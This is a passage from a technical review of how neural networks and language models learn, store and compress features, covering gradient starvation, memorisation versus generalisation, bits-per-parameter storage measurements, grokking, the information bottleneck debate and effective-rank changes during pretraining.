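These differences affect common methods for studying networks. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two highest-variance directions of a hidden layer, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it identified the hard one no better than chance until they kept at least four directions. Similarly, some language models answered science questions just as well without their ten highest-variance directions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders may also miss low-variance features, because their squared reconstruction error gives more weight to high-variance ones.

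### Complex winners and unneeded features

Features that are easy to learn don't always dominate a network's representations. Lampinen and colleagues found that in ResNets trained on images of single objects, shape accounted for the most variance, although it was the slowest property to learn and colour the fastest. With three objects per image and two-way labels, the balance shifted back towards colour and texture. In multilayer networks, training with Adam and moderate dropout produced a slight bias towards hard features by the end of training, while plain stochastic gradient descent still produced a bias towards easy ones.

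The ResNet result is also a reason not to use variance to predict which of two competing features will be more readable. When colour and shape both predicted the same label in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, colour remained more readable than shape in ResNet-50. Shape had the most variance in the other setting, although the datasets and networks were not identical.

The choice of optimiser can also affect what a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on clusters of points and proved that gradient descent learns a linear rule, while Adam learns a nonlinear rule closer to the best possible one. But Adam did not help with the crescents of Pezeshki and colleagues, so its advantage depends on the data.

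Networks also keep features that are irrelevant to the task. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, training weakened irrelevant information but did not remove it. They could still recover individual inputs from the last hidden layer with about 80% accuracy, even when those inputs belonged to a feature unrelated to the label.

Language models can also learn features that don't help predict the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) divides the gradient into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next token, the pre-cached part from later predictions that can use the current hidden vector, and the shared part from using the same weights at many positions. The last two parts can strengthen a feature that has no value for the next token, so judging features only by next-token prediction could make a useful one seem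 unnecessary.

### Does starvation happen in language models?

Several papers from 2026 apply the idea to language models, but they describe different mechanisms. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) approximates the loss near a solution as a quadratic bowl that is much steeper along directions related to syntax than along those related to meaning, so gradient descent corrects syntactic errors first. In an exact quadratic, however, progress along one of these directions doesn't reduce the gradient along another, so semantic features would still be learned, only later.

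*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that frequent, easy tokens use up the training effort before a model learns rare, important ones. Frequency can delay learning, but predicting "the" correctly at one position doesn't reduce the error on a technical term at another, so the harder token still contributes to the gradient. Starvation in the original sense requires two cues that help predict the same token. A direct test would remove the easier cue from the training text and check whether the model then learns the harder one.

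In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) identify another reason a model can fail to learn a useful signal. A language model scores far more tokens than its hidden vector has dimensions. During training, the prediction errors for all those tokens pass back through the output layer, which removes any component orthogonal to the columns of its weight matrix. Godey and Artzi measured a loss of 95% to 99% of the gradient's norm and found in controlled pretraining runs that this bottleneck can make even trivial patterns unlearnable. In this case the prediction error is still large, but most of it never reaches the layers that could build the missing feature.

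## When does a network store examples instead of general features?

A network trained on a limited set of examples can lower its loss by storing the examples themselves, without learning any general features. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues couldn't do this because it trained on an endless supply of new inputs, so no example repeated. In a finite training set, each example repeats on every pass, and the network can represent it as one more feature. When the network stores examples in overlapping directions, this is compression in the first sense, superposition.

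### Polygons of examples

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy model on finite datasets. The model had 10,000 equally important features, a width of 2 and p = 0.001, so an input had about ten active features. They scaled every input to length 1 and varied the number of training examples, T.

When the network was trained on few examples, the feature directions formed no recognisable shape, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. When it was trained on many, the directions of five features formed a pentagon, and the network mostly didn't represent the other 9,995 features.

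Examples suit superposition well because, like mutually exclusive features, they never occur together. Two random examples here also share an active feature only about 1% of the time. Suppose that none do, and that all the hidden vectors have length R. Reading an example along its own direction gives R², and reading it along a neighbour's direction gives R² cos(360°/T). The biases and the ReLU can turn these readings into exactly 1 and 0 if they differ by at least 1, which requires

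R² ≥ 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)).

For five examples, the minimum is 1.45, the same as for a pentagon of on/off features. It rises to 46 for 30 examples and 507 for 100. Two dimensions could hold any number of perpendicular examples with unlimited numerical precision, but in practice rounding and weight decay limit R.

Storing an example reduces the training loss by a smaller fraction as the training set grows. Storing 50 examples perfectly would remove 5% of the loss if there are 1,000 examples, but only 0.05% if there are 100,000. Five of 10,000 equally common features account for about 0.05% of the loss, however many examples there are. In a large enough training set, a network therefore reduces the loss more by representing directions that many examples share than by storing individual examples.

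Networks can learn general features from datasets small enough that memorising would give a lower training loss. The first experiments produced memorising networks up to about 1,000 examples, general features above about 10,000, and uninterpretable networks in between. The researchers later tried more learning rates and reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* that the uninterpretable results came from failed optimisation in a very narrow layer. Memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, although above about 1,000 the best networks stored clusters of related examples instead of single ones. The original networks had therefore learned general features between about 10,000 and 500,000 examples, even though memorising would have fitted the training data better.

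In a comment published with the paper by Henighan and colleagues, Adam Jermyn examined when general features appear. They appeared once the training set contained each feature about ten times, whether features were common or rare. Changing the strength of weight decay did not move this point. The pattern was less clear in wider layers. Jermyn also repeated a single example five times in a set of 30,000. The network stored that example in place of one of its five general features.

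### A peak in the test loss

As the toy model's training set grew, its loss on new inputs rose before it fell. Researchers call this pattern double descent, and it also occurs when they enlarge the model instead of the dataset. The loss peaked between the dataset sizes where networks stored examples and those where they stored features.

The size of the peak is uncertain. Because every input has length 1, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1. Test loss in the original experiment peaked at about 1.01, barely worse than that, but reached 5,000 in Jermyn's replication. Neither side could explain the difference. Another researcher, Marius Hobbhahn, also found the peak with a tenth as many features and with other loss functions.

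Henighan and colleagues also saw double descent in wider layers, where training gave more consistent results, so failed optimisation at width 2 probably doesn't fully explain it. Double descent was strongest with weak weight decay.

### How many bits fit into the weights?

Language models can also store only a limited amount of training data. Researchers express this limit in bits per parameter (trained weight), and two early measurements were about 2 and about 3.6.

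The lower figure comes from *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained GPT-2-style models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people with random attributes, such as a birth date and an employer. One person's attributes take 47.6 bits to specify, and the name adds a few more, so a million people amount to about 55 million bits. They used the models' loss on names and attributes to work out how many of these bits each model had learned. When the training text stated each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When it stated each fact 100 times, the figure fell to about 1.

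Other text in the training data can reduce how much factual knowledge a model stores. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored about 20 times less knowledge from facts that appeared 100 times. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models store when the data has nothing to learn except the examples themselves. Each training sequence was 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the number of bits a model stored rose and then levelled off, at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers. The widely quoted 3.6 is a rounded estimate for the 16-bit models. A model with 6.86 million parameters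 stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 35,700 sequences.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) reduced each fact to three tokens, such as "Paris", "capital of" and "France", and searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that recalled every fact. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, reaching 19 for 49,920 facts.

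This is still consistent with the earlier finding that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Each entity had its own token, so the table of token vectors grew with the data, and in the largest model it held 99% of the parameters. Counting all parameters, the models trained on the six largest datasets stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the figure from 2024.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured a much lower value, 0.785, for small transformers that had to learn one random label per input. The table compares the four designs.

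| Study | Data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in varied sentences | Names and attributes, but not the wording | About 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | Every bit saved on any token | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Facts of three tokens | Only datasets recalled without a single error | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per input | Every bit saved on the labels | 0.785 |

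These figures measure different quantities. A model trained on biographies also uses some of its weights to learn how sentences work, which the count leaves out. Random sequences have no sentence structure to learn, and partly learned sequences add to their total. Training length also differs. A model trained on 35,700 random sequences would have gone through the dataset about 57,000 times, whereas each biographical fact was stated 1,000 times. All the figures are lower bounds in one respect, since a better training method might store more.

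### Weights and hidden vectors

The amount of information a network's weights can store and the number of features its hidden vectors can represent are separate limits. Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 and changed how they were distributed. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a hidden vector width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the model needed a width of 45. Counting all parameters, the two models stored similar amounts of information per parameter, about 2.2 bits in the first case and 1.8 in the second, although the second model's hidden vectors were more than seven times as wide.

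A layer's weights restrict what it can compute. Adler and Shavit derived their lower bound on the number of neurons by counting the bits that the weights must hold. But the storage measurements rely on the models' outputs, so they can't show whether a stored fact has its own direction, as a stored example does in the toy model.

### When the data exceed the limit

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web text, where a model can learn general patterns as well as memorise passages. To separate the two, they compared each model with a larger one trained on much more text. They counted information about a training passage as memorised only if the smaller model predicted the passage better than the larger one did.

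As the training set grew, memorisation by this measure first rose and then fell. The loss on new text rose as the data approached the model's storage limit and dropped quickly once the data exceeded it, so double descent appeared here as well. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model that can't store every passage has to share information between passages, which produces general patterns.

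With the largest training sets, the models completed passages they had trained on about as often as passages they had never seen, so a correct completion no longer showed that a model had stored the passage. This result applies to typical passages in a dataset without duplicates. A passage that appears many times can still be worth storing, like the repeated example in Jermyn's experiment.

### Does compression cause generalisation?

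If running out of capacity to store examples makes a network generalise, compression would be a cause of generalisation and not just a side effect. Researchers have mostly tested this idea on grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new examples. Compression here means weights with a shorter description, a smaller norm (overall size) or a lower effective rank.

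Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute grokking to weight decay. A network can fit the training data by memorising it or by learning the general rule. The network memorises faster than it learns the rule, but memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the weights needed for the rule stay the same size. Above a critical dataset size, the rule gives equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

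The theory predicted that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if it continued training on a dataset below the critical size. Nobody had reported this effect before, but it occurred in small transformers trained on modular addition. Their accuracy on new examples fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The dataset size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory also predicted.

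DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured compression more directly. They rounded the weights and removed weak singular directions as far as possible without changing the loss by more than a fixed amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program. The file grew while networks memorised and shrank as they generalised. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty kept large files and never generalised. The effective rank of the weights also fell during generalisation, but some of the networks were directly penalised for high effective rank. Theory links shorter descriptions to smaller errors on new data, but even the smallest files were too large for the theoretical bound to guarantee anything.

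However, networks can sometimes generalise without their weights shrinking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay, even as the weight norm kept growing. Varma and colleagues accept that such cases make their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent itself may favour the general rule, much as weight decay does. Effective rank fits some of these cases better than weight norm. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that networks trained on 90% of the data without weight decay still generalised as their effective rank fell, though this doesn't show which change caused the other.

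A network can also generalise when it has room to memorise its training examples. Song and Ye trained transformers of different sizes on division modulo a prime number. Some of the smaller models had enough capacity to memorise all their training examples, yet they generalised without a delay. They seem to have found the rule before they could finish memorising, because memorising takes much longer when it uses more of a model's capacity. The fitted curve gives a memorisation time of about 37 passes through the data when random labels fill 10% of a model's capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill 50%. Larger models memorised first and generalised later, a delay known as grokking.

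The researchers used these times to predict that no model size would show grokking in every run for primes above about 168. The prediction held for the two larger primes they report, 197 and 199. Limited capacity can thus favour general features by slowing memorisation, well before the capacity runs out.

Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, tested whether a network must stay compressed to keep generalising. Transformers learned to track how deeply brackets were nested, and they generalised only when training included weight decay. Xu then took a network that had generalised and continued training it with and without weight decay. Without weight decay, the weight norm ended at 40.4 instead of 15.3, but accuracy on new examples was still 97.3%, compared with 98.2% with weight decay. Weight decay therefore helped these networks reach the general rule, but they did not need it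 to keep the rule.

Weight decay made nesting depth harder for a linear probe to recover from the hidden vectors, but did not remove it. The linear probe reached an R² of 0.85 with continued weight decay and 0.99 without it, while a small nonlinear probe reached 0.99 in both cases. Contrary to the simple account of compression, the memorising network was more compressed in the second sense, with 81% of the variance in its representation of depth along a single direction, compared with 34% in the network that generalised.

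## Do networks discard what prediction does not need?

A network that has learned a general rule no longer needs most details of its inputs. If it discards them, inputs that differ only in those details become hard to tell apart from their hidden vectors, which is compression in the third sense. According to an influential theory, training does this even when the objective doesn't explicitly require it, in a separate phase that begins once the network fits its data. But the evidence for that phase depends heavily on how researchers measure information, and the hidden vectors of large models keep a great deal of information that the current prediction doesn't use.

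### Mutual information and the bottleneck objective

Mutual information is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For an input X and its hidden vector Z, it is

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

The entropy H(Z) is the average of −log₂ of the probability of each value of Z, and H(Z|X) is the entropy that remains once we know X.

Suppose an image X shows a circle or a square, in red or blue. All four combinations are equally likely, and the label Y is the shape. A representation Z that records both properties has four equally likely values, so H(Z) is 2 bits. X determines Z, so H(Z|X) is zero and I(X;Z) is also 2 bits. Only one of those bits concerns the label, so I(Y;Z) is 1 bit.

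The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, is the problem of finding the representation that minimises

I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z).

The first term rewards discarding information about the input, the second rewards keeping information that predicts the label, and β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

| What the representation records | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Objective at β = 2 |
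|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shape | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shape, but wrong 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 2, the best choice is to record the shape and discard the colour. If β is below 1, recording nothing is best, because a representation computed from the input can't hold more information about the label than about the input (the data processing inequality).

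Ordinary training minimises a different objective, the average −log₂ p loss. With the best possible output layer, this loss is H(Y|Z), which equals H(Y) − I(Y;Z). Lowering it therefore raises I(Y;Z), but I(X;Z) doesn't appear in it. The first two rows of the table both have zero loss, so forgetting the colour doesn't lower the loss. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that reports of compression during training were surprising for this reason.

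### A second phase of training

The reports began with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They trained small tanh networks to apply a yes-or-no rule to the 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs. To measure information, they divided each neuron's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and treated the list of bin numbers as Z. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands more.

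Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to the random batches used in training. Once the error is small, the gradient's variation between batches is larger than its mean, so the weights drift at random. They argued that this drift removes input information that the label doesn't require, and believed that it largely explains why deep networks don't overfit. When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, however, this phase of drift also removed information about the label.

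Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code and then replaced tanh with ReLU. With this change, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They explained the difference with a single neuron that receives a normally distributed input through a growing weight. With tanh, the neuron's activity at first spreads over more bins, but a large weight pushes almost all of it close to −1 or 1, so only two bins are used and the measured information falls to about 1 bit. A ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive values keep spreading over more bins as the weight grows.

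They also found that tanh networks compressed about as much when every step used the whole dataset, which removes batch noise, the proposed cause of compression. Some networks compressed and still overfitted, while others generalised well without compressing, so compression did not reliably accompany its proposed benefit, better generalisation.

During public peer review, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck* and cite a review by Geiger, in which six studies had found a compression phase, six had not, and nine had mixed results.

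### What the bins measured

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2018) showed that the disputed quantity I(X;Z), the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer, cannot change in these tanh networks. The networks have no noise and a strictly increasing nonlinearity, so different inputs almost always produce different hidden vectors. I(X;Z) is therefore 12 bits throughout training for 4,096 equally likely inputs, and infinite for continuous inputs. The rises and falls in the earlier plots came from the binning used to estimate it. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves flattened towards 12 bits.

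Researchers trained networks with a little random noise in every hidden neuron so that the amount of information about the input could change. It falls when hidden vectors move so close together that the noise blurs them. In the smallest example, a tanh neuron separates the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. As the weight grows, the outputs for those three inputs reach the neuron's lower limit one after another. Four equally likely, distinguishable inputs carry 2 bits, but only 0.81 bits remain once three of them have merged.

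In a noisy version of the 2017 network, the hidden vectors of each class also gathered into clusters as the information fell. In networks without noise, the binned measure also tracked clustering. So the original experiments had detected real clustering, similar to neural collapse but milder, and not a strict loss of information. Good performance did not require clustering or compression. When Goldfeld and colleagues kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, both disappeared, and test accuracy was 98% instead of 97%.

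The choice of nonlinearity affects compression less predictably than the first exchange suggested. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found compression with ELU and Swish, two functions that have no upper limit. With ReLU, whether compression occurred depended on the starting weights.

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the measurement problem by restricting each neuron to a small number of values during training. Such a network does lose information, and they could calculate exactly how much. The output layer always had a compression phase. The only hidden layer that also had one was the last layer in tanh networks, and no ReLU layer did. Networks with many neurons per layer lost no information, even at low precision. This is the best evidence on the original claim, and it partly supports both sides. The 2017 result wasn't merely an artefact of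 binning, but it doesn't extend to ReLU networks or wide layers.

Measuring only total information about the input can also miss a loss of information about the irrelevant part. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the target, and calculated information by assuming a fixed amount of noise in the hidden layer. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while total information about the input kept rising. The fall happened while the network was learning the relevant inputs, not in a later phase.

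### *Learning is Forgetting*

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, applied the theory to language models. They argue that pretraining is lossy compression, much as an MP3 file drops frequencies people can't hear. They call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity. Binning every neuron would take far too much memory in a large model, so they used a soft-entropy estimator.

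1. Scale each hidden vector to length 1, which leaves only its direction.
2. Pick 100 random reference points on the unit sphere and take the cosine between the vector and each point.
3. Convert the 100 cosines into probabilities with a softmax, adjusted for the layer's width so that different models are comparable.
4. Average these probabilities over all positions in the text. The entropy of the average, divided by log 100, gives H(Z) on a scale from 0 to 1.
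5. Do the same using only the positions that have a particular input, average the results over all inputs according to their frequency, and subtract this from H(Z).

The last step requires inputs that occur repeatedly, and long contexts almost never do, so Conklin and colleagues used n-gram back-off. They replaced the preceding text with its last one to four tokens, and the following text with an equally long stretch. All estimates for next-token prediction came from 10,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens.

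Conklin and colleagues tracked OLMo2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. Its expressivity rose first. Then, as the loss levelled off, its complexity fell over a long second phase. During this phase, expressivity held steady with single tokens but fell with three or four. In each case, the ratio of expressivity to complexity, which they call optimality, moved towards 1, the value they treat as the bound on optimal compression. The 32B model followed a similar path. The 1B model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound.

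They also compared 47 finished models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks.

| Measure, from single tokens except in the last row | Rank correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people preferred | 0.76 |

### How far the result can be trusted

The two-phase pattern is fairly robust. It remained when Conklin and colleagues halved the number of reference points and when they used two other collections of text. It is less clear that the pattern means the network is forgetting information.

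The estimator ignores the length of hidden vectors. In the toy model, when a single feature is active, the vector's direction identifies the feature and its length gives the feature's value, so the estimator would miss the value. Features with little variance also barely affect the cosines, even though language models can depend on them, as Li and colleagues found using science questions.

Using local context in place of the whole input causes a deeper problem, because complexity can then fall without the model forgetting anything. With single tokens, complexity measures how strongly the current token determines the hidden vector's direction, so a model can lower it by building more of the surrounding context into the vector. Conklin and colleagues' results fit this reading, since the better models devoted a smaller share of their information to the current token and a larger share to the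 tokens before it. This doesn't fully explain the fall, because complexity also fell when they counted three or four tokens, though even then the vector could hold more of the context from before those tokens.

The sample is large for single tokens but small for longer sequences. If every four-token sequence occurred only once, step 5 would give the same result for the preceding and the following text, and optimality would be exactly 1 for any model. This could explain part of the rise in optimality with longer contexts. Conklin and colleagues warn that their four-token estimates are noisy, and they compare model sizes using three-token estimates.

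They also acknowledge that their bound is looser than the true information bottleneck frontier, which they could not compute for large vocabularies. The difference matters whenever the target is uncertain, as the next token nearly always is. In the example with shapes, suppose the label matches the shape only 90% of the time. Recording only the shape is still the most compact way to keep everything relevant, but it gives 0.53 bits about the label for 1 bit about the input, so its optimality is 0.53. A nearly useless representation that gets the shape wrong 40% of the time has an optimality of 0.64, so a higher ratio doesn't always mean a better trade-off.

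When X is a single token, 1 is not a true upper bound either. The data processing inequality applies to the whole input, and the hidden vector also contains information from earlier tokens, which can help predict the next one.

The correlations are real but modest. A rank correlation of 0.52 accounts for about 27% of the variation in the models' ranking, and models from the same family aren't independent cases. Conklin and colleagues also adjusted for the number of parameters, but better data or longer training could still raise both optimality and benchmark scores. Optimality did not predict how well models follow instructions (correlation 0.07). The stronger correlation with preference information may partly reflect ability, since the preferred answers were often more accurate.

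The effect of size isn't settled either. In the older Pythia family, the 1.4B model went through both phases, while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger model was trained on too little data, since both Pythia models were trained on only about 7.5% as many tokens as OLMo2 1B. If so, compression depends on the amount of training relative to the model's size, and small models may compress too with enough training.

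### What the hidden vectors keep

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely get different hidden vectors. The exceptions are mostly deliberate choices, such as rounding the network's numbers coarsely or giving two tokens the same vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from hidden vectors to the model's output probabilities. Both the proof and the extension ignore the limited precision of real computers, and neither shows that the information about the prompt is easy to use.

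In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much unneeded detail remains easy to read. They showed pictures to three models that process both images and text, and asked for a one-word answer on whether each picture contained a certain object. They trained linear probes to recover details that the question did not mention. When the question was not about people, a probe on the best hidden layer detected whether a photograph contained a person with 93% to 94% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. In artificial scenes, probes estimated the number of other objects with an average error of 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 2.0 for the baseline.

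The scores for "yes" and "no", the two tokens the answer depended on, contained almost none of this irrelevant detail. A probe on those two scores did no better than chance at detecting a person. With the scores of several hundred tokens, accuracy returned to between 90% and 92%, so the irrelevant details were still present in the models' output.

### Where a pressure to forget could come from

Since the loss doesn't penalise extra information, any pressure to discard it must come from side effects of storing it. One possible side effect is that noise causes more errors when capacity is limited. Suppose a single neuron has a range from −1 to 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.3, and must encode the shape in the earlier example. If it also encodes the colour, it needs four values, such as −1 and −1/3 for the two circles and 1/3 and 1 for the two squares. Noise then pushes the value across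 zero, giving the wrong shape, 6.7% of the time. If the neuron encodes only the shape, at −1 and 1, this happens 0.04% of the time. Discarding the colour therefore lowers the prediction loss, unless a second neuron is free to encode it.

Limited width can also push a network to discard features it doesn't need, even without noise. In the toy model, a feature with zero importance only interferes with the others, so training lowers the loss by shrinking its direction. Width alone doesn't force a network to lose information, though, because a narrow layer can encode it in very fine differences between values, as Goldfeld and colleagues note.

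Weight decay shrinks the weights on an irrelevant input even when the network has spare capacity, because no prediction error pushes them back up. If a hidden value is the input times a weight w, plus noise, and the input and noise are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the hidden value carries ½ log₂(1 + 100w²) bits about the input. That is 3.3 bits when w is 1, 0.5 when w is 0.1 and 0.007 when w is 0.01. Without noise or rounding, any nonzero weight would preserve all the information, so weight decay removes information by making the signal small enough for noise or rounding to obscure it.

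The design of transformers also helps preserve information, because each layer adds its output to the existing hidden vector. A detail stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Fedzechkina and colleagues cite evidence that these residual connections inhibit compression, and they add that a general-purpose model has no fixed target to define which details are irrelevant. For example, a person in the background of an image doesn't help answer a question about a bicycle, but the next question may be about that person.

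## How do representations change shape during pretraining?

Transformers keep much of the information in their input, but the way their hidden vectors spread it over directions changes during training. Researchers can track this change in Pythia and OLMo, whose developers saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at many points during pretraining. The loss falls almost steadily, while the effective rank, which measures compression in the second sense, falls, rises and then falls again.

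### Collapse, expansion and contraction

Li and colleagues ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint. They collected the last layer's hidden vector at the final token of each passage and calculated the effective rank of these vectors. OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion went through three phases:

1. **Collapse.** The effective rank drops rapidly at the start of training, while the learning rate (the step size) is still rising. At step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B produces repetitive text that has little to do with the prompt.
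2. **Expansion.** The effective rank grows two- to threefold.
3. **Contraction.** Variance concentrates along the dominant directions, and the effective rank falls again.

The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers, with other datasets and with passages of other lengths. It may continue past the third phase, since OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training.

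To find out what the models learned in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of an ∞-gram model. This model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts from what followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, that stretch was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases. The correlation between the two models' probabilities rose during the expansion and peaked near its end. Accuracy on TriviaQA then rose steeply, mostly during the contraction, while accuracy on the SciQ science questions improved in both phases.

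Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short phrases during the expansion and how to use longer contexts during the contraction. The timing fits, but TriviaQA is an imperfect test of long-context use because its questions also require stored facts, which a model may need more training to acquire.

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same sequence in 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, but measures how hidden vectors vary between the tokens of one long document instead of between passages. It uses the participation ratio, 1/(q₁² + … + qₘ²), where the qᵢ are again the shares of variance. This ratio gives dominant directions more weight than the effective rank does. For shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 1.92 instead of 2.56. In the model's deeper layers, the participation ratio dropped sharply, recovered and fell again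 late in training, ending at about 27 in a model of width 2,048.

The initial collapse seems to come from starting with random weights, not from anything specific to language. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) trained transformers on time series, which are sequences of measurements. The effective rank collapsed in nearly all layers when the weights started out random, but fell only moderately when the model had already learned language.

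Training data can also affect how far the later contraction goes. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), models trained on formal logic before text had a much lower effective rank in the middle and late stages of language pretraining.

### A linear model that contracts

The stepwise theory of linear networks predicts the first two phases. In the earlier example with two modes, the effective rank fell while the stronger mode grew, then rose as the weaker one caught up. The rank never fell again, so the contraction needs another explanation.

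Li and colleagues found one in a linear model trained on −log p, using an approach that Pezeshki and colleagues had developed for gradient starvation. Each input belongs to one of several classes, which stand for the possible next tokens. Let H be the table of hidden vectors, with one row per input, and let W hold the output weights. The table R contains the prediction residual for each input and class. If the inputs are perpendicular, so that learning one doesn't affect another, gradient descent gives

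dH/dt = RWᵀ and dW/dt = HᵀR,

up to the learning rate. If H and W start balanced, with HᵀH = WWᵀ, they stay balanced and share the same hidden directions with the same strengths. The strength zₖ of direction k then changes at the rate

dzₖ/dt = gₖzₖ,

where gₖ measures how well the residuals match the inputs and classes that this direction connects.

At the start of training, the model gives every class about the same probability, so every example has a residual of similar size. A class with 100 examples therefore has about 100 times as much influence as a class with one, and the model learns frequent tokens first. Directions also grow in proportion to their current strength, so new information tends to go into directions that are already strong.

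However, proportional growth alone doesn't lower the effective rank. If two directions grow from strengths of 2 and 1 to 3 and 1.5, they still carry 80% and 20% of the variance, and the effective rank stays at 1.65. It falls only if the residuals also make the stronger direction grow by a larger factor. Growth to 4 and 1.2, for example, would lower it to 1.33.

The evidence for this comes from simulation, where frequent classes separated first and their hidden vectors then spread out as the model's predictions became more confident. When the rare classes began to separate, there were too few dimensions for them to have their own directions, so the model reused existing ones. After about 200 steps, the strongest direction was growing faster than the second, and the effective rank fell.

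Li and colleagues then changed one condition at a time.

| Version of the model | Effective rank after the initial phase |
|---|---|
| Unequal class frequencies, fewer dimensions than the classes need, −log p loss | Rises, then falls |
| Equal class frequencies | Keeps rising |
| Three dimensions for four classes | Keeps rising |
| Squared error | Rises, then soon levels off |

The third version has no bottleneck because three dimensions are enough for four classes, whose directions can form a tetrahedron. With squared error and unequal frequencies, the model learned only the most frequent classes, so the rare classes whose arrival caused the contraction in the first version never separated.

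Language models meet all three conditions. They train on −log p, some tokens are far more common than others, and the vocabulary is much larger than the model's width. But Li and colleagues tested these conditions only in the linear model, so a transformer's representations could also contract for other reasons, such as weight decay, which their equations leave out.

### Why weak directions still matter

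After the contraction, a model can still need information that lies outside its few dominant directions. In the SciQ test described earlier, Pythia-1B did no better than guessing with only its top ten directions and lost no accuracy without them. Even the top 50 directions contain little of what the models need for this task.

| Model | All directions | Without the top 50 | Only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
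| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.835 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.308 |

The dominant directions may still be useful for other purposes, such as predicting ordinary text. In SciQ, the model chooses among four answers to the same question, so a direction that raises or lowers all four scores equally has no effect on the choice.

The contraction coincides with better performance. In the six models that Li and colleagues tested, SciQ accuracy was higher when the effective rank was lower during training, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89. This doesn't show that the contraction causes the improvement, because two quantities that both change with training time can correlate this strongly without any direct link.

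*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared finished models by the effective rank of their output matrix, which turns the last hidden vector into token scores. Models with nearly identical losses could have very different effective ranks, and performance on unfamiliar data depended on the loss rather than the rank. Some very small models performed well with an extremely low effective rank, but got much worse when the researchers rounded their weights to fewer bits.

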